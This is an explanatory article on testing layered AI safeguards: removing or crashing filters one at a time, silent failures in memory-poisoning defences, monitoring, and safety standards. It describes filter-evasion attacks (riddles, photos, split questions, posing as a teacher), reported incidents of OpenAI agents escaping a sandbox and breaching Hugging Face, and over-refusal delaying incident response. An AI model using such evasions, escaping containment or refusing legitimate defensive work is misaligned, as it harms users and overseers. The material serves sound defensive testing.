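| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

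The three methods that companies can adopt most cheaply share five of the seven failure conditions. A developer who uses all three has several layers, but a model that learned to fake good behaviour might get past every one. Dung and Mai consider debate and representation engineering a more promising pair, because the only failure condition they share is that the model's good behaviour does not carry over to new situations. It is unknown whether developers can combine the two in practice, and nobody has yet shown that debate works in a highly capable general system.

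The table is based on argument rather than experiment, and the researchers call their analysis exploratory. It records only whether a condition has a non-negligible chance of defeating a method, so it can't be used to estimate c. Two methods that share five conditions that almost never arise might fail together less often than two that share one condition that arises constantly. The table is more useful as a list of joint failures to look for than as an estimate of risk.

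Dung and Mai left monitoring out of the comparison to keep it focused. They regard it as a promising part of a defence in depth because it works so differently from training. When training has failed, an external filter that checks a model's replies can still block a harmful one, unless the model has learned to write replies the filter can't recognise.

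## How can a developer test that no single failure leaves the system open?

The school can find out whether its chatbot still refuses question 7 by turning off the filters and asking it. A developer with several layers of safeguards has to repeat this test for each layer, using a separate copy of the system so that real users stay protected. It is sensible to attack the whole system first, then remove the layers one at a time, then make them crash, and finally check that the alarms and fallbacks work.

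### Removing one layer at a time

The developer should decide what counts as a pass before seeing any results. The school might accept 10 successful attacks in 100 with any one layer missing. A company worried about biological weapons would want far fewer.

Testers then attack the complete system and record which layer stopped each attempt. The developer repeats the attacks with one layer turned off at a time, turning each back on before testing the next. Filters are easy to turn off, but trained refusals are in the weights, so testing without them requires a version of the model that never had refusal training or has lost its effects. A school that rents its chatbot can't make that version and would have to ask the provider for results.

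Suppose the school has an input filter, a chatbot trained to refuse exam questions, and an output filter. The invented figures below show how many attempts out of 100 gave a pupil the answer to question 7.

| Attack | All layers on | Input filter off | Refusals off | Output filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question typed out plainly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Question turned into a riddle | 1 | 1 | 2 | 58 |
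| Photo of the question | 2 | 2 | 3 | 71 |
| Pupil claims to be a teacher checking the answer key | 2 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Question split into two innocent sums | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A developer can find a single point of failure by reading along each row and looking for a jump in successful attacks when one layer is off. The photo attack worked twice with every layer on and 71 times with the output filter off, because the input filter can't read pictures and the chatbot refused only 29 times. The output filter is therefore a single point of failure for photos and riddles. Making it more accurate wouldn't help when it crashes, so the school needs an input filter that reads images or a chatbot that refuses more reliably.

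No layer is a single point of failure for the two sums, because none of the layers stops them. If the school had tested only the plainly typed questions in the top row, every figure would be zero and the system would seem to have three good layers.

The refusals stop 29 of 100 photos when the output filter is down, but when the filter is working, removing them raises the number that get through only from 2 to 3. Removing one layer at a time undervalues a backup, so a developer who wants to drop a layer to save money should also test what happens when that layer and another are both missing. Three layers can be on or off in eight combinations, and seven layers in 128.

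Testing every combination in full would take many runs. Timm and colleagues had a similar problem with 1,500 attacks, so they tested them in stages. An attack first had to work on half of 8 requests in a domain, then on half of 24, and only attacks that passed both stages were tested on all 72. A developer can use the same method but must screen the attacks separately for each combination of layers. If the school kept only attacks that did well against the full system, it would discard the photo before finding out how much depended on the output filter.

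Small samples and poor grading can also hide a weakness. If none of 100 attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 3%. The automated graders that Timm and colleagues used rarely called a failed attack a success, but they missed 23.6% of the real successes in a human-labelled sample. A grader with that miss rate would still detect a jump from 2 to 71, but it might put a layer just inside the school's limit of 10 when the true figure was 13.

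Testers should also have time to adapt their attacks to each combination. If they only replay attacks written for the full system, they may miss easier ones. For example, a pupil who knows that the output filter is down doesn't need to get around it by asking for a story about a farmer.

### Breaking the layers on purpose

Turning a filter off in its settings shows how well the other layers work without it, but an unexpected failure may have a different effect. For example, the program might skip a disabled filter but freeze when the same filter stops responding. Engineers look for such problems through fault injection, which means deliberately causing faults and watching what the system does.

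In the school's system, a tester could stop the filter's server, delay its verdict until the program times out, make the filter return an error or an empty verdict, and overload it with messages. After causing each fault, the tester sends question 7 in plain words and then asks what a hypotenuse is. A fail-closed system should reject both messages. In a fail-open system, the reply to question 7 shows whether the chatbot refuses on its own.

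The test has to include the program that calls the filter, because that program can determine whether a filter failure lets requests through or blocks them. It also has to cover every route to the model, including any agent built on it. Some of the test faults should affect several layers at once, such as a power cut to a server that runs two filters, because a shared cause can account for nearly all of the requests that two layers both miss.

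### Why a silent failure is worse

Layers of defence can also break one another. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) tested four defences against memory poisoning, an attack in which someone plants text that an AI agent stores and later treats as fact. The first defence looked for phrases typical of planted instructions, and the second blocked text that didn't come from the user. The third had a language model judge whether each new message was suspicious. The fourth, a reranker, had the model judge whether to trust each stored memory before the agent used it.

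When Bhowmik wrapped the defences around one another, the reranker raised an error on every question. It needed direct access to the stored memories, but in the stack it had to go through another defence. The fault existed only in the assembled system, so a test of the reranker alone couldn't have found it.

That failure was easy to notice and fix. The other five problems that Bhowmik reports produced plausible results without raising an error. In earlier code, if a check still failed after several retries, the program recorded the item as safe. In one run, 2 of 320 verdicts defaulted to "trust" this way. In another case, some of the work had run on the wrong language model. Bhowmik had reported that the reranker cut the agent's accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, but the change of model accounted for 2.9 of those points.

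A silent failure is worse than a visible one mainly because it lasts longer. The service described earlier receives 100 harmful requests a day. If its fail-open filter crashes and staff restore it in 10 minutes, on average fewer than one harmful request gets through unchecked. If a wrong setting disables the filter and nobody notices for 90 days, 9,000 get through, apart from any that another layer stops. An attacker may also find the fault before the operator does, and any tests the operator runs in the meantime may give false reassurance.

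An absence of alarms doesn't show that a layer works, because a broken layer produces the same log as a working one with nothing to block. Bhowmik's first two defences blocked nothing in 2,250 messages. The second could not have blocked anything, because the test conversations didn't record where each message came from and the program treated them all as the user's.

Operators can catch many silent failures with little effort by sending a known harmful message at regular intervals and checking that each layer flags it. If the school did this every hour, it would notice a disabled filter within about an hour. The school would need a separate verdict from each layer, because otherwise the output filter could flag the message and no one would notice that the input filter had failed.

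Developers can also detect failures by counting verdicts. Bhowmik's corrected setup verifies that each defence has returned exactly one verdict for every item it should have checked. If a service handles 1,000,000 requests and its filter returns 999,000 verdicts, 1,000 requests have gone unchecked.

OpenAI also looks for misses while its monitoring system is running. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the company sends a random 5% of the activity cleared by its first layer to a second layer for review. This can reveal kinds of bad behaviour that the first layer doesn't recognise, but it finds rare misses slowly. If the example filter missed five harmful requests a day, a 5% sample would include one of them about every four days, along with roughly 50,000 other requests each day.

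### Do the alarms and fallbacks work?

An alarm is useful only if somebody responds and can stop the problem. OpenAI tested its new alarms on a recording of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the company's agents had escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is good evidence that the alarms would have caught that incident, but weaker evidence that they would catch future ones, because OpenAI already knew what had happened and the recorded agents couldn't change their behaviour to avoid detection.

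The September incident, in which OpenAI's automatic stop failed, shows why a test has to cover every step from detecting a problem to stopping the model. Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged the model's internet access within 15 minutes and that a person began to review the alert three minutes later. The system would have passed a test that ended when the alert arrived.

OpenAI has since built a central control that can halt a model's further output within 35 seconds of a stop command, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The control doesn't rely on each training job to shut itself down. That removes one weakness, but many jobs now depend on the control, so OpenAI should test it regularly too.

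Staff should test fallbacks at full load, because the school's page of worked examples may open instantly for one tester but fail when every pupil opens it at once on the last evening of the exam. They should also check that the system returns to normal afterwards, since service stays reduced for as long as the fallback is on.

### What published standards require

The AI Security Leaderboard's Minimal Standard requires that no known or easily found version of the jailbreaks it covers can reliably get dangerous help from a model. Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of safeguards, including independent input and output filters, and compare them to the engines of a plane that can land safely after losing one. But the standard doesn't test whether a system stays safe after losing a layer, because testers send requests through the public interface, as customers do, and can't turn layers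 off. A system with one excellent filter could therefore pass even if that filter lets requests through when it breaks.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers: state what the safeguards must achieve, describe them, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessment, and decide whether all this is enough. The evidence can include attacks on "all safeguards combined or individual components", so testing layers separately is optional. The Institute also recommends that outsiders gather or assess some of the evidence. The steps don't include a simulated outage, but a developer could reasonably add one to the reassessment plan.

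The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with parts of the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess severe risks from their most advanced models and to use safeguards that hold up under adversarial pressure. Layer-removal tests would be a good way to show that safeguards meet this standard, but the commitment doesn't obviously require companies to run them or to simulate a crash. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out the company's rules for models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. These rules cover models it has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally.

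In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes the ideal as a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risks like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that such arguments are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power.

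OpenAI's guidelines include some tests of separate layers. Developers should repeatedly attack the sandbox (the closed environment that confines a model during training), the infrastructure around it and every service the model could reach, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They should also pause a run automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, as IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports. The run therefore fails closed when people miss an alarm. The guidelines cover only training, so they don't apply to a chatbot that a school is already using.

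| Guidance | Tests of separate layers | Tests of outages |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal Standard | Not required | Not required |
| AI Security Institute's principles | One possible kind of evidence | Not among the five steps |
| EU Code of Practice | Not clearly required | Not clearly required |
| OpenAI's safety-case proposal | Recommended for the sandbox and services around it, in training only | Runs should pause if nobody answers an urgent alert |

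In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that OpenAI's list is good but that completing it wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about relying on a list of risks, since it can't include a danger nobody has thought of. He would also count an attempted violation as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. That would help developers test layers, because if only the last layer stopped an attempt, the others had already failed.

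OpenAI has since extended some of this work beyond training. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. In each review, the company evaluates the model and its safeguards and asks whether the combined protections are sufficient. That is the right overall question, but a good combined result can come almost entirely from one layer, as it does for the photo in the school's table.

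### What more layers cost

In Bhowmik's study, the four defences required little extra computing. The first two added no tokens because they didn't call a language model. The third increased token use by 1.5%, the fourth, a reranker, by 3.0%, and all four together by 4.5%. No defence caused a detectable loss of accuracy, though the study could easily have missed a loss of one or two percentage points.

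Measuring accuracy alone missed some of the harm to ordinary use. The conversations contained no attacks, yet the reranker withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions when it ran alone and from 8.0% in the full stack. An outside annotator, with Bhowmik deciding the unclear cases, reviewed 50 sampled decisions to withhold a memory and found only 2 justified. Another 26 removed something relevant to the question, but only 3 of those turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The reranker saw each memory without the question or the memory's source message. Bhowmik suggests supplying both, which would use more tokens.

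These overheads may not carry over to other systems. The study covered five conversations and simple versions of the defences, and the checks on new messages blocked only three messages per run. Filters that trigger more often could interfere with one another more. OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents needs much more computing, an estimated 20% of what the monitored models use, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Anthropic's newest filters add less than 1%, so the number of layers is a poor guide to how much computing a system's defences need.

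Layers also add delay. If the input filter, the chatbot and the output filter run in turn, the pupil waits for all three. The school can run the input filter alongside the chatbot and hold back the reply until the filter finishes, but it then pays for answers to requests that the filter blocks. Running them together is riskier for an agent, which might send an email before the filter has checked the request.

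Fail-closed layers add downtime too. If three filters were each available 99.9% of the time and their outages were independent, the service would be down for about 26 hours a year, compared with about 9 hours with one filter. Trained refusal has no outages of its own, which is a good reason to strengthen it before adding a third filter.

### Refusals during an emergency

Wrongly blocked work may be the most serious drawback of safeguards for people who defend computer networks. In *The safety penalty*, an article for Cisco's security research group, Talos, Bianco (2026) complains that safeguards stop analysts from examining malicious software or understanding how an attack works. During an attack, analysts can't recover the time they lose to each refusal.

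Bianco's main example is Hugging Face's response to the July break-in. The company's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, and switching to the open model GLM-5.2 delayed the response. He points out that most organisations couldn't have switched so quickly, while attackers can choose a model that doesn't refuse. He advises security teams to track how often models refuse and either keep a fallback ready or use a model that won't refuse.

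OpenAI had already addressed this kind of complaint in general terms in December 2025. According to Coulton's *OpenAI* (2025), a Bloomberg news brief, it planned to reduce risk through layers of safeguards, improve its models for defensive work, and bring experienced defenders into an advisory group. Anthropic responded by offering Mythos 5 to trusted defenders. Both companies accept that defenders need more help than the public, but they want to know who is asking, because an attacker can make the same request and call it an investigation.

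Bianco's complaint is a persuasive argument for giving verified defenders more access, but a weaker one for removing the filters for everyone, since giving attackers a stronger model could still do harm even though they already have open ones. Developers should still take his proposed fallback seriously. If a security team switches to a model with few safeguards because of strict filters, the developer's layers no longer protect any of that work.

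A developer can also use layer-removal tests to look for this problem. The harmless test requests should include real incident-response tasks, and testers should record which layer refuses each one. If the input filter causes most of the refusals, the developer can relax it for verified teams without changing the model. If the refusals come from the weights, those teams need a differently trained model. Either way, teams have to be verified before an incident, because a team that applies during one will lose more time waiting for approval.
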